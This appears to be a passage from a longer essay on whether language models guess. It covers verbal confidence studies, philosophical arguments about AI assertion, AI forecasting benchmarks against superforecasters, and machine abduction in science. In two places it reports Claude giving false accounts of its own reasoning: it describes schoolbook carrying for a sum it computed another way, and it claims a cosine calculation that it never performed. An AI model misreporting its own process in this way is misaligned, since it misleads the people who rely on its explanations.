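Kumaran and colleagues showed larger models their own earlier answers and asked them to rate their confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings had correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the corrected probabilities, and distinguished right answers from wrong ones less reliably than the probabilities did. But the ratings helped to predict when the models would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities.

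Confidence may be just the strength of the evidence that produced the answer (a first-order account), or it may come from a separate process that evaluates the answer (a second-order account). *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) explains that only a second-order system can detect, after committing to an answer, that it may have made a mistake. Kumaran and colleagues think their results fit the second-order account but don't prove it. They also found little hidden information in Gemma about which answers were right. When they used its internal activity to compare a right answer with a wrong one, the right one ranked higher at most 59% of the time, against 50% by chance.

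Models can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it did the sum, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. So neither the words "I'm guessing" nor a confident tone is enough to show whether a model is guessing.

### Whose guess "my guess is March" would be

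Suppose that a language model prints "my guess is March" when someone asks about an obscure person's birthday. If this is a guess, it is the model's and not that of the company that made it. The company's employees have probably never heard of the person, so they can hardly have guessed the birthday. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, discuss a comparison by the philosopher Philip Nickel that could suggest the guess is the company's. A father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour, and she speaks the words, but the request is his. Williams and Bayne reply that a typical conversation with a chatbot has nobody in the father's position.

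Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that language models can't be concerned with truth and that their makers designed them to produce text that merely looks like a statement of fact. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A guess differs from bullshit because the person guessing does care. Suppose a tourist asks two locals the way to the station, and neither knows. One guesses, saying "left, I think" because most of the traffic goes that way. The other says "left" to get rid of the tourist, without caring whether it is right.

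The most direct reply is that indifference to truth is itself an attitude, and a program without attitudes can't have it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a definition in which a bullshitter tries to deceive people about what he is up to. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. This may be right about the word "bullshit", but it doesn't help anyone who thinks models guess, because a program that isn't enough of an agent to bullshit probably isn't enough of one to guess.

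A better reply is that a model's outputs differ in how much they depend on the truth. When Anthropic asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, researchers could see it compute the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. They called the second answer bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The contrast suggests that Hicks and colleagues accurately describe some of what models do, but not all of it. A model that abstains when its confidence is low also doesn't behave as though any plausible answer will do.

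Other critics doubt that a model's words mean anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that they don't, because no intention to communicate lies behind them, although people can still use them to learn true things. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that the words are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a make-believe that users take part in. On this view, somebody guesses March only within the make-believe, just as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street only within the stories. Mallory holds that people can still learn from the make-believe, and compares chatbots to scientific instruments, which also inform people without meaning anything by it.

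There are also reasons to think that chatbots can make assertions. Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and that people treat a falsehood in a story differently from one in an answer. Chatbots also defend what they have said, give reasons for it and withdraw it when shown that it is wrong, as speakers are supposed to do. But Williams and Bayne also set four requirements that chatbots may not meet: understanding the words, being able to have beliefs and intentions, keeping track of what the listener thinks, and being subject to the rules that govern assertion.

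Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that something can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and others can sanction it when those outputs are wrong. Pretraining gives a model the function of producing likely text, not true text. They agree with defenders of chatbots that further training for correctness may supply the right function, but they think even models trained this way can't be sanctioned.

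They illustrate this with a thermometer that has a button for reporting bad readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Its users keep track of how reliable it is, but nobody would say that their complaints punish it. The difference, in the paper's view, is that losing credibility is bad for a speaker. It could be bad for a machine only if the machine had interests, which would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that withdrawing a mistaken claim is enough for assertion.

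But guessing requires less than assertion. Someone who says "it's March" can expect a complaint if it isn't, but saying "my guess is March" warns the listener that it might not be. People can also guess silently, and nobody can sanction a guess they never hear. So even if Butlin and Viebahn are right about assertion, a model might be able to guess. It might even guess without being able to announce the guess, because announcing is something a speaker does to a listener.

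Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position, on which chatbots make proto-assertions, an early form of assertion. They reason that there must be such a form because children don't go from babbling to full assertion in one step. Guessing may have an early form too. When a toddler points at a fox and says "dog", it is hard to say whether she is guessing, and a theory that required a definite answer would be less believable.

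### What each side could accept as evidence

Experiments could test some of this disagreement. Researchers could ask a model for a thousand people's months of birth and note when it says "my guess is". If the phrase reflects the model's internal confidence, it should be rare for people like Einstein, common for people like Kalai, and more often followed by a wrong month. Increasing that confidence should turn "my guess is March" into "March". Kumaran and colleagues did a similar experiment on abstaining, but not on the words "my guess". If the phrase appeared just as often whatever the model's confidence, those who think that models guess should concede that it is only a figure of speech, though they could still say that the model was guessing without reporting it.

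Belief is harder to test, but people expect beliefs to fit together. If a model says that someone was probably born in March, and then that the same person was probably born in the second half of the year, it is doubtful that it has any opinion about the birthday. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, investigate whether such norms of coherence apply to language models. Consistent answers would support the claim that a model has beliefs, though a well-kept database is also consistent. Contradictions would weaken that claim without refuting it, because people contradict themselves too.

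Hicks and colleagues could look for cases in which the most common text is false. If plausibility alone determined what models write, they should repeat popular misconceptions, and pretrained models often do. Kalai and colleagues note that further training reduces this. An objector can answer that the trainers care about truth and the model merely responds to their rewards. This objection about borrowed aims is no stronger here than it was against Samuel's program.

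An intention to communicate, which some people require, would have to be about what the reader will come to believe. Anthropic found that Claude, when writing a rhyming couplet, picks the last word of the second line before it starts the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit". This shows that a model can plan beyond the next word, but the plan is about words, not the reader's beliefs. For Butlin and Viebahn, even an intention about the reader's beliefs would be too little if the model had no interests.

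People hold these different standards because they disagree about what language and thought are. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the same explanation for disputes over language models in general. There is already fairly good evidence that some models guess, if a guess is an answer given under uncertainty by something whose uncertainty affects whether it answers. But if a guesser must be conscious, we can learn very little about whether models guess from how they answer questions about birthdays.

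## Language models in forecasting tournaments

Forecasts are a good test of the claim that a machine only returns what people have put into it, because nobody knows the answers yet. Adam Kalai could have supplied the right date when DeepSeek-V3 made up dates for his birthday, but nobody can tell a forecaster who will win the next election. If a program does better than chance on hundreds of such questions, its makers can't have stored the answers.

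### How ForecastBench works

Researchers used to test models on events that happened after the models' training data ended. But it is hard to be sure when the data end, and later training can add newer facts, so a model that seemed to forecast an event might have been trained on reports of it. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using only questions about future events.

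About half of the questions, which Karger and colleagues call dataset questions, come from data series such as share prices or counts of protests. Software generates them by filling in a template. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. The other half, which they call market questions, come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from websites that collect forecasts. A typical one is whether a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election.

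Each answer is a probability, and the Brier score measures how far it was from what happened:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose that the true chance of an event is 70%. The last column gives the average score for each forecast:

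| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Forecasters in a tournament do best on average by giving the probability they actually believe. The scoring therefore rewards a model for reporting how unsure it is, while most tests of factual knowledge reward it for answering confidently even when it is unsure.

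### From a clear gap to a near tie

In July 2024, Karger and colleagues gave 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.096, the public's scored 0.121, and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

The models then improved steadily. In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that the two best systems were 0.017 points behind the superforecasters. That is about the difference between forecasting 70% and 73% for an event that happens. One system, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged eight forecasts from an early version of its model Grok 4.20. The other, from the company Cassi, split each question into smaller ones, searched for recent news and combined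 forecasts from several models.

In April the superforecasters still led on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Epoch AI explains that on the newer scale used for these figures, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It could not statistically distinguish the best systems, from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, from the superforecasters. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. For the others it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with parity but don't prove it, because the test could easily miss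 a small real difference.

The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the current models have answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, and on market questions it does this by subtracting the market's own score. It acknowledges that this kind of adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, when discussion and updating are a large part of what makes them good. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome. The objection is a little overstated, since Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see and discuss each other's forecasts for roughly half of the nine-day experiment. But a team that could revise its forecasts for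 months might well have done better.

The forecasting website Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving the same questions to its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and to bots, which are programs built on language models. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It picks the team of ten bots for the main comparison by their results on other questions, so a bot can't get in through luck on the shared ones. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team was 20.03 points behind the Pros in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points behind in spring 2026.

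*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest figures, from 1 December 2026. The Pros were ahead of the bots by 0.26 points per question, which is nearly a tie (p = 0.935), but four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot.

Bots have also won contests open to everyone. In September an AI took first place in the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The developer of the winning AI had spent less than 150 hours on it. This is weaker evidence than the contest with the Pros, because the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and a single tournament involves a lot of luck.

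### Copying the market price

Each market question on ForecastBench comes with the market's price on the day the organisers compiled the questions. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar means traders collectively think the event has about a 36% chance. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 model had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The model may have done little more than repeat them.

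A program that reads "36%" and prints "36%" will get a respectable score, but the traders did the forecasting. They read the news, disagreed with each other and risked their money. The program only repeats their guess, much as the pupil who hears "Canberra" repeats a known answer.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the market instead of with each other. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, none did demonstrably better, and the results for the other 85 were inconclusive. In a separate comparison, the organisers' own models scored a median of 51.5 on the 100-point scale without seeing the price and 68.1 when shown it. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9, so on average the models made their forecasts worse by departing from it.

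The calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes the 442 as having done worse than the price they saw, which was ten days older. This makes the test a little harder than it sounds, because the market had had more time to absorb the news. Some of the 442 might have matched the older price. The models that scored 51.5 also lacked the research tools of the leading systems, so their results are weak evidence of how well those systems would do without the price.

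Human experts don't clearly pass the test either. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that now have answers, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market. This lead was not significant after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The uncorrected p-value of 0.017 would be fairly good evidence in a single test, but among 527 forecasters, a few should look this good by luck. Cassi's slightly larger lead was not significant after the correction either.

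Dominus still takes both results seriously because other people had singled out these two forecasters beforehand. That reason is fair for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for topping the leaderboard, and luck may have helped put it there.

The superforecasters had seen the prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying the price would have given almost the same answer, but this person had considered whether the market was wrong. As Dominus acknowledges, a high correlation with the price can't show whether a program is copying the price or judging it. Cassi's system does something similar to what the superforecaster did. It makes its own forecast first, and if that differs a lot from the price, a language model reviews the disagreement and may change the forecast.

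Improving on the market price when departing from it is a better sign of independent forecasting. Suppose the price implies a 60% chance and a forecaster gives 75%. If the event happens, the forecaster's squared error is 0.0625 and the market's is 0.16. If it doesn't, the forecaster's is 0.5625 and the market's is 0.36. The forecaster does better by 0.0975 in the first case and worse by 0.2025 in the second, so the departure improves the average score only if the true chance is above 67.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. A forecaster who keeps improving on the price must know something that it doesn't reflect.

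The Financial Times looked for such departures by testing an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market data. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI had been below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but their extra certainty barely improved their score, which was 0 instead of the 0.0064 that a forecast of 92% would have earned. If there had been no cut, they would have scored 1, the worst possible.

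Dataset questions are much less open to the copying objection. ForecastBench supplies a recent value from the series, such as a chess player's current rating, but no market price. Copying that rating doesn't give the probability that it will rise. Yet models have done better on these questions than on market questions. They matched the superforecasters in May 2026, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. Copying therefore can't explain the models' success in general, but it does weaken the claim about market questions, which the institute considers in some ways the better test of human-like judgment.

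### What a good score rules out

Samuel could rightly say that a forecast of the number of protests in Niger next month follows from the program, its training and the news it has read, but the actual number doesn't follow from any of these. The program has instructions and evidence but not the answer, like the exam candidate who crosses out wrong options and picks from the rest.

Only good scores over many questions can establish this, because a program that printed random probabilities would sometimes be right. Some questions are also nearly settled when the forecasters get them. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and predicting those outcomes takes little foresight. But luck and easy questions cannot fully explain the success on dataset questions and the close contest with the Pros.

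So the strongest version of the argument from being told fails here. Nobody told these programs the answers, because nobody had them.

As with the light sensor wired to print "X" or "O", a good score doesn't show that the programs are guessing. A computer simulation of the atmosphere can also give very accurate probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain, but most people would say that meteorologists used it to make a forecast rather than that it guessed tomorrow's weather. Even a one-line program could score better than chance by looking up and printing how often something has happened before.

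The way language models forecast looks more like guessing. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and 212 sources, the system estimated the chance at 7%. Its stated reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that fifty years of work on vaccines had failed, and that few people would bother with a daily nasal spray for a mild illness. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%.

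If a person gave that answer for those reasons, we would call it a guess. A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence of guessing, because its account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, as Claude's account of how it added numbers was. People also invent reasons for what they already think, but we don't rely on their reasons alone to decide that there is someone doing the guessing.

It may also be unclear whose guess a forecast is. xAI's entry was an average of eight forecasts, and it may not have matched any of them. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If an event happens, forecasts of 60% and 80% score 0.16 and 0.04, which is 0.10 on average, while their average, 70%, scores 0.09. The superforecasters' entry was a median for the same reason, and a median of several people's forecasts isn't necessarily anybody's opinion. We know that each of those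 people made a guess, but it is disputed whether the machines did.

If a forecaster has beliefs, those beliefs should be consistent with one another. ForecastBench tested this in 2024 by pairing questions and asking for the probability of each combination of outcomes, for example that the US stock market reaches a record and the economy also enters a recession. The best model scored 0.130 on a set that included these pairs. The superforecasters hadn't seen the pairs, but multiplying their separate forecasts, as though the events were unrelated, would give them a score of 0.076.

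More recent models may be better at this. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that about a year earlier, models were still significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought machines had caught up with the best people on ordinary questions but were probably still behind them on conditional ones.

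### Extrapolation and speculation

Someone could object that even machines that forecast well merely extend the past into the future. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the company's Warren Hatch told the New York Times that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, machines are "backward looking by definition". On this view, extrapolation is a kind of calculation, while speculation requires imagining something the past doesn't contain.

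Metaculus's own bots seem to extrapolate partly because their instructions tell them to. The standard instructions tell the model to write down what will happen if nothing changes, and to remember that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

But the same advice comes from what works for people. According to Astral Codex Ten, the usual winning strategy is to find out how often similar things have happened and then adjust slightly for what is different about the present case. Even Good Judgment's best example of human judgment fits this description. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders bet that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Fed had given no sign of changing course and they expected it to go on as before, and they were right.

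*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a human forecaster who works with an AI company, suggests that people often use judgment because a proper analysis would take too long. A machine can do in half an hour what would take this forecaster a week, so it needs judgment less. If so, some of what looks like human insight is a quick substitute for extrapolation that machines do in full.

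A 2010 study suggests how much people add to simple extrapolation. Prediction markets had errors only 3% smaller than those of basic statistical models for sports results, and 6% smaller for films' box office takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that these gains are larger than they sound. In sports, the market's advantage over the better statistical model was half as large as the benefit of knowing the teams' records at all. Bettors evidently know something that a team's record leaves out. But what they know, such as that a player is injured, may matter only because of how teams have done without such players before.

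Extrapolation is guessing in the full sense. Dividing last year's total by twelve is calculation, but saying that next year will be similar goes beyond the data and may be wrong. Simon likewise distinguished finding a pattern from claiming that it will continue. Under Achinstein's definition, an extrapolation that rests on known evidence isn't speculation, but only because it is better supported.

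People do seem to need something more when the past is a poor guide, and progress in AI itself is the best current example. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but a run of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance. People who reasoned from one big idea, that AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power, often did better.

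The big idea is itself a trend that researchers found by plotting the results of earlier models, so this case doesn't show speculation beating extrapolation. Both groups extended the past but disagreed about which part of it to extend. That choice depends on an explanation of why AI improves, and a forecaster can get a good Brier score by adopting someone else's explanation without coming up with a new one.

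## Language models proposing scientific hypotheses

Someone has to think of an explanation before a forecaster can use it. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He later explained a much smaller oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. Peirce called forming this kind of hypothesis abduction, and many people who doubt that machines can speculate think it is the one step machines can't take.

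### Peirce's schema

Peirce set abduction out as a short argument:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

For Le Verrier, C was the path of Uranus and A was the unknown planet. The argument gave him only a reason to suspect that the planet existed, not yet a reason to believe it. It supports Neptune no better than it supports Vulcan, the nonexistent planet he proposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

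The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that nobody gets a new idea this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction*. The hypothesis already appears in the second premise, so Le Verrier must have thought of the planet before he could use the argument. Peirce himself says in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* that the premise must already contain the whole content of A. In his later writings, he attributed new hypotheses to an instinct for guessing well. Frankfurt found this puzzling too, because a hypothesis would then come from both an instinct and an inference.

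In *Abductive Computational Systems*, Sood, Grace and colleagues (2025) separate two problems: coming up with hypotheses, which philosophers call fill-up, and choosing among them, which they call cut-down. Peirce's schema helps a little with cut-down but not at all with fill-up, and Sood and colleagues find the same gap in a more recent formal version.

A program could easily apply the schema to a hypothesis that somebody gave it, so the dispute about machines has to be about fill-up, the step of coming up with a hypothesis. Nobody has a good account of how people do this, so it is hard to argue that machines do it in the wrong way. An objector needs some other reason to think that machines can't do it at all.

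### Larson's argument

According to a review from the Independent Institute, Erik Larson's main argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is that human-level intelligence requires abduction and nobody knows how to program abduction, so computers don't have human-level intelligence. *The limits of logic*, a review in The Critic, describes abduction as guesswork, speculation and intuition, so the argument would also be a reason to doubt that computers can guess.

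In the 1980s and 1990s, programmers tried to make computers guess by developing abductive logic programming, which works backwards from an observation to its possible causes. Suppose a programmer enters the rules that rain makes a lawn wet and that a sprinkler makes a lawn wet, and lists rain and sprinklers as things the program may assume. Given a wet lawn, the program finds both causes. If the programmer adds that the day was dry, the program discards rain and keeps the sprinkler. It will never suggest a burst pipe, because the programmer didn't list one. Larson told TechTalks, in *Abductive inference*, that these systems only reformulated logic programming, "which is a variant of deduction". Sood and colleagues report that such systems work well for diagnosing faults but struggle with open-ended problems.

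Larson's second premise fairly described programs that people write by hand, but it doesn't follow that no computer can do abduction. That would follow only if computers could do nothing except what people know how to program, which is close to what Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine. Training gives a reason to doubt that computers are so limited, since nobody knew that Nanda's network would add numbers by using positions on a circle until researchers analyzed it. Whether a trained language model can come up with hypotheses is a separate question.

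### Einstein's jump

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) asks whether a language model with the knowledge available to Albert Einstein could have invented general relativity, his theory of gravity, and argues that it couldn't. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, and the paper also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: LLMs can't jump*.

In 1907 Einstein was writing a review of his earlier work on relativity when it occurred to him that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed elevator that is accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor rises and hits both at the same moment. To the physicist, they seem to fall side by side, as they would on Earth without air. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, the effects of gravity and acceleration are the same. Physicists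 call this the equivalence principle, and by 1912 it had led him to propose that gravity bends light and slows down clocks.

The mathematics took another three years. Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations by 1913, but dropped them because they wrongly thought the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein went back to the idea in 1915. That November he submitted four papers in four weeks, and the last contained the finished theory.

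Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced the equivalence principle. Induction finds rules that fit the data, and Newton's rules already fitted almost perfectly. Their only known failure was that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than they predict, by 43 arcseconds a century, or one full turn in about three million years. A program looking for a better fit would have had almost no error to reduce, and Zahavy thinks it might have added a planet like Vulcan instead. Deduction can't supply the principle either, because it works out what follows from premises, and the principle was a premise.

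Zahavy concedes that a modern language model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity, and might even avoid his mistake with Grossmann. It could also choose the most likely explanation from a list of known ones, as a doctor does with symptoms. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* explains that the hard part is inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. Hypothesizing Neptune would not count, since astronomers already knew about planets. Zahavy thinks Einstein invented such a cause by imagining how it feels to fall, which a system that has only text can't do, though one that could act inside a realistic simulation of the physical world might be able to.

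The argument from missing data is weaker than it looks. Zahavy quotes Einstein, who called the law that all bodies fall with the same acceleration "uncommonly peculiar." Newton's theory predicted this correctly but did not explain it, so it was a surprising fact in Peirce's sense even though it did not contradict the theory. A program that searched only for wrong predictions would miss it, but one that searched for unexplained coincidences might find it, and physicists had been writing about it since Newton.

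Zahavy also infers what machines can't do from how Einstein made one discovery. Einstein imagined an elevator, but there may be other ways to reach the same idea. A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1907 and ask it why all bodies fall at the same rate.

### Whether the jump needs a body

Yong Zheng-Xin replied to Zahavy in August 2026 by pointing to another route to general relativity, according to Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. Richard Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory, assumed that a massless particle carries gravity, and reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. The theory therefore doesn't depend on Einstein's elevator thought experiment. But someone still had to propose the particle, Feynman knew which equations he was trying to reach, and the quantum theory he used didn't exist in 1907.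 So the example doesn't show that a machine could have reached the theory before Einstein.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, gives an example of a machine proposing something. On 10 July 2026, during a technical review, a person showed Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting shift in the distances between objects after a gravitational wave has passed. The instruction was to search the web for similar-looking images and check their sources for ways to improve the theory in the figure. It didn't mention any other field.

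Part of the figure showed a sphere covered in short lines with an arrowhead at each end. Claude remarked that maps of weak lensing are conventionally drawn this way. Weak lensing is the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the gravity of matter in front of them, and astronomers use the Kaiser–Squires method to infer where that matter is from the distortion. Claude then proposed that the figure's subject and weak lensing had the same mathematics, and listed the corresponding quantities.

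The drawings look alike for a reason. A line with matching ends, whether bare or with arrowheads, looks the same after half a turn, and so do the quantities that both groups of physicists were drawing. But plenty of unrelated things look alike, so the proposal needed checking. Both theories break a pattern on a sphere into components numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Apart from a fixed factor, both multiply component ℓ by

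(ℓ − 1) × ℓ × (ℓ + 1) × (ℓ + 2)

This is 0 for components 0 and 1, 24 for component 2, and 120 for component 3. Both theories therefore lose the first two components and treat the others the same way. The proposal would have failed if the numbers had differed.

Identity abduction is Farmer's term for the hypothesis that two apparently different structures are really one. A proposal counts only if nobody supplied the match in advance, it states exactly what corresponds to what, it has a consequence that others can check, and the checking comes after the proposal. These conditions also fit guessing quite well, since they require the answer to come before the evidence that would confirm it.

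Farmer is careful not to claim too much from one episode. A person supplied the search strategy, the first checks were part of the same workflow as the proposal, and nobody has independently repeated them. Farmer did not find the match in earlier work, but does not claim that it is new. The match is also between two pieces of mathematics and doesn't propose a new cause for something in the world. Farmer doesn't expect the method to produce explanations of that kind, which Zahavy cares about most. So the example counts against the claim that all abduction needs a body, but it doesn't refute Zahavy's claim about new physical theories.

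### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda agree that abduction doesn't require a body. They argue that it requires errors to cost the system something, which is a version of the objection that a guesser needs a stake in being right. Their condition is

∂E/∂ε > 0

Here E is the energy that an operation uses and ε is how far its answer is from the truth. The formula means that energy must rise with error. A language model with fixed weights fails this condition, because it uses no more electricity to print a false sentence than to print a similar true one. Balani and Panda conclude that nothing would force it to give up a bad theory.

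Balani and Panda's main example is Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts of hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. They say classical physics predicted that a hot object would give off infinite energy at high frequencies, a problem physicists call the ultraviolet catastrophe. They say Planck had no dataset to compress, and they think he found the prediction so intolerable that he had to change the rules.

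Historians of physics, including Martin Klein and Thomas Kuhn, describe these events differently. Planck was trying to account for spectra that experimenters in Berlin had measured. He had accepted a formula by Wilhelm Wien that worked well at high frequencies. In October 1900, Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum showed that it failed at low ones, and within days Planck had a new formula that fitted the measurements. He justified it only in December, by dividing energy into units of hν. The name "ultraviolet catastrophe" dates from 1911.

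The table compares the average energy each formula gives a vibration, as a share of the classical value. T is the temperature and k is a constant, so at a given temperature hν/kT rises with frequency.

| hν/kT | Classical | Wien | Planck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The catastrophe is in the bottom row, where the classical value is far too high. Planck was dealing with the top row, where Wien's formula was far too low and the classical value was nearly right. Balani and Panda themselves say that his formula already fitted the data before he introduced the units of energy. They also quote his later remark that he had to find a theoretical interpretation "at any cost", which makes sense if he had a formula that worked but didn't know why it worked.

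The example therefore doesn't support their claim about cost, but it does support their reply to Zahavy, because Planck didn't imagine any bodily experience and nobody could have read the units of energy directly from the measurements.

Balani and Panda's condition is also too strict for people. Someone who wrongly believes that Canberra is on the coast doesn't use extra energy because of it, at least until the belief conflicts with something, such as a map. Conflicts can make a language model use more energy too, since a model that writes out its reasoning may write much more after a check fails. Their other example, Ludwig Boltzmann, counts against them. Other physicists made life hard for Boltzmann because he insisted that atoms were real, but he was right, so his hardship came from a true belief.

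In one set of tests, a Llama model with 70 billion weights got 100% of familiar physics problems right but only 17% of unfamiliar ones. Its token probabilities were about equally spread out in both cases, so their spread didn't indicate that the model was more likely to be wrong on the unfamiliar problems. This is a good reason to distrust that model's confidence, but the result doesn't hold for every model. GPT-4o's confidence helped to predict when it would abstain.

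Balani and Panda's conclusion is about giving up an established theory. They contrast this with an ordinary guess, which people lose little by revising, so even if they are right, their argument doesn't show that guessing requires having something at stake.

### Explanations learned from people

Another doubt is that a language model's hypotheses may just repeat human ones. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that these models have a "stochastic core" and only an "abductive appearance". If someone describes footprints under a window and a missing laptop, a model may suggest a burglary. In their view, the model is continuing the text in a likely way rather than performing abduction. Its training text is full of people explaining things, and a model trained only on astrology would explain the same events by the stars.

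Floridi and colleagues also point out that models produce explanations without checking them against the world. That is true of a model that only writes text, but it is an odd reason to deny that the model does abduction. Coming up with a hypothesis is separate from testing it, and Peirce's abduction ends with a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Le Verrier, for example, worked out where to look for Neptune and wrote to an observatory, where others found it.

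The point about learned patterns is harder to answer. People also learn patterns of explanation, so having learned them can't rule out abduction. But when a model gives a familiar explanation for a familiar kind of event, nobody can tell whether it has worked anything out. Cases where the right explanation is not in the text it learned from would be better evidence.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tried to construct such cases in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put sample replies into a conversation, as though GPT-4o had written them, and asked for its name. After German replies it often answered "Pangolin", which required connecting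 them to a description it had seen only in training. But it struggled to name the other two, and replies in Axolotl's style made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". The experiment shows that a model can sometimes find an explanation it couldn't have copied from a similar example, but not that it does so reliably.

### How well models do on tests of abduction

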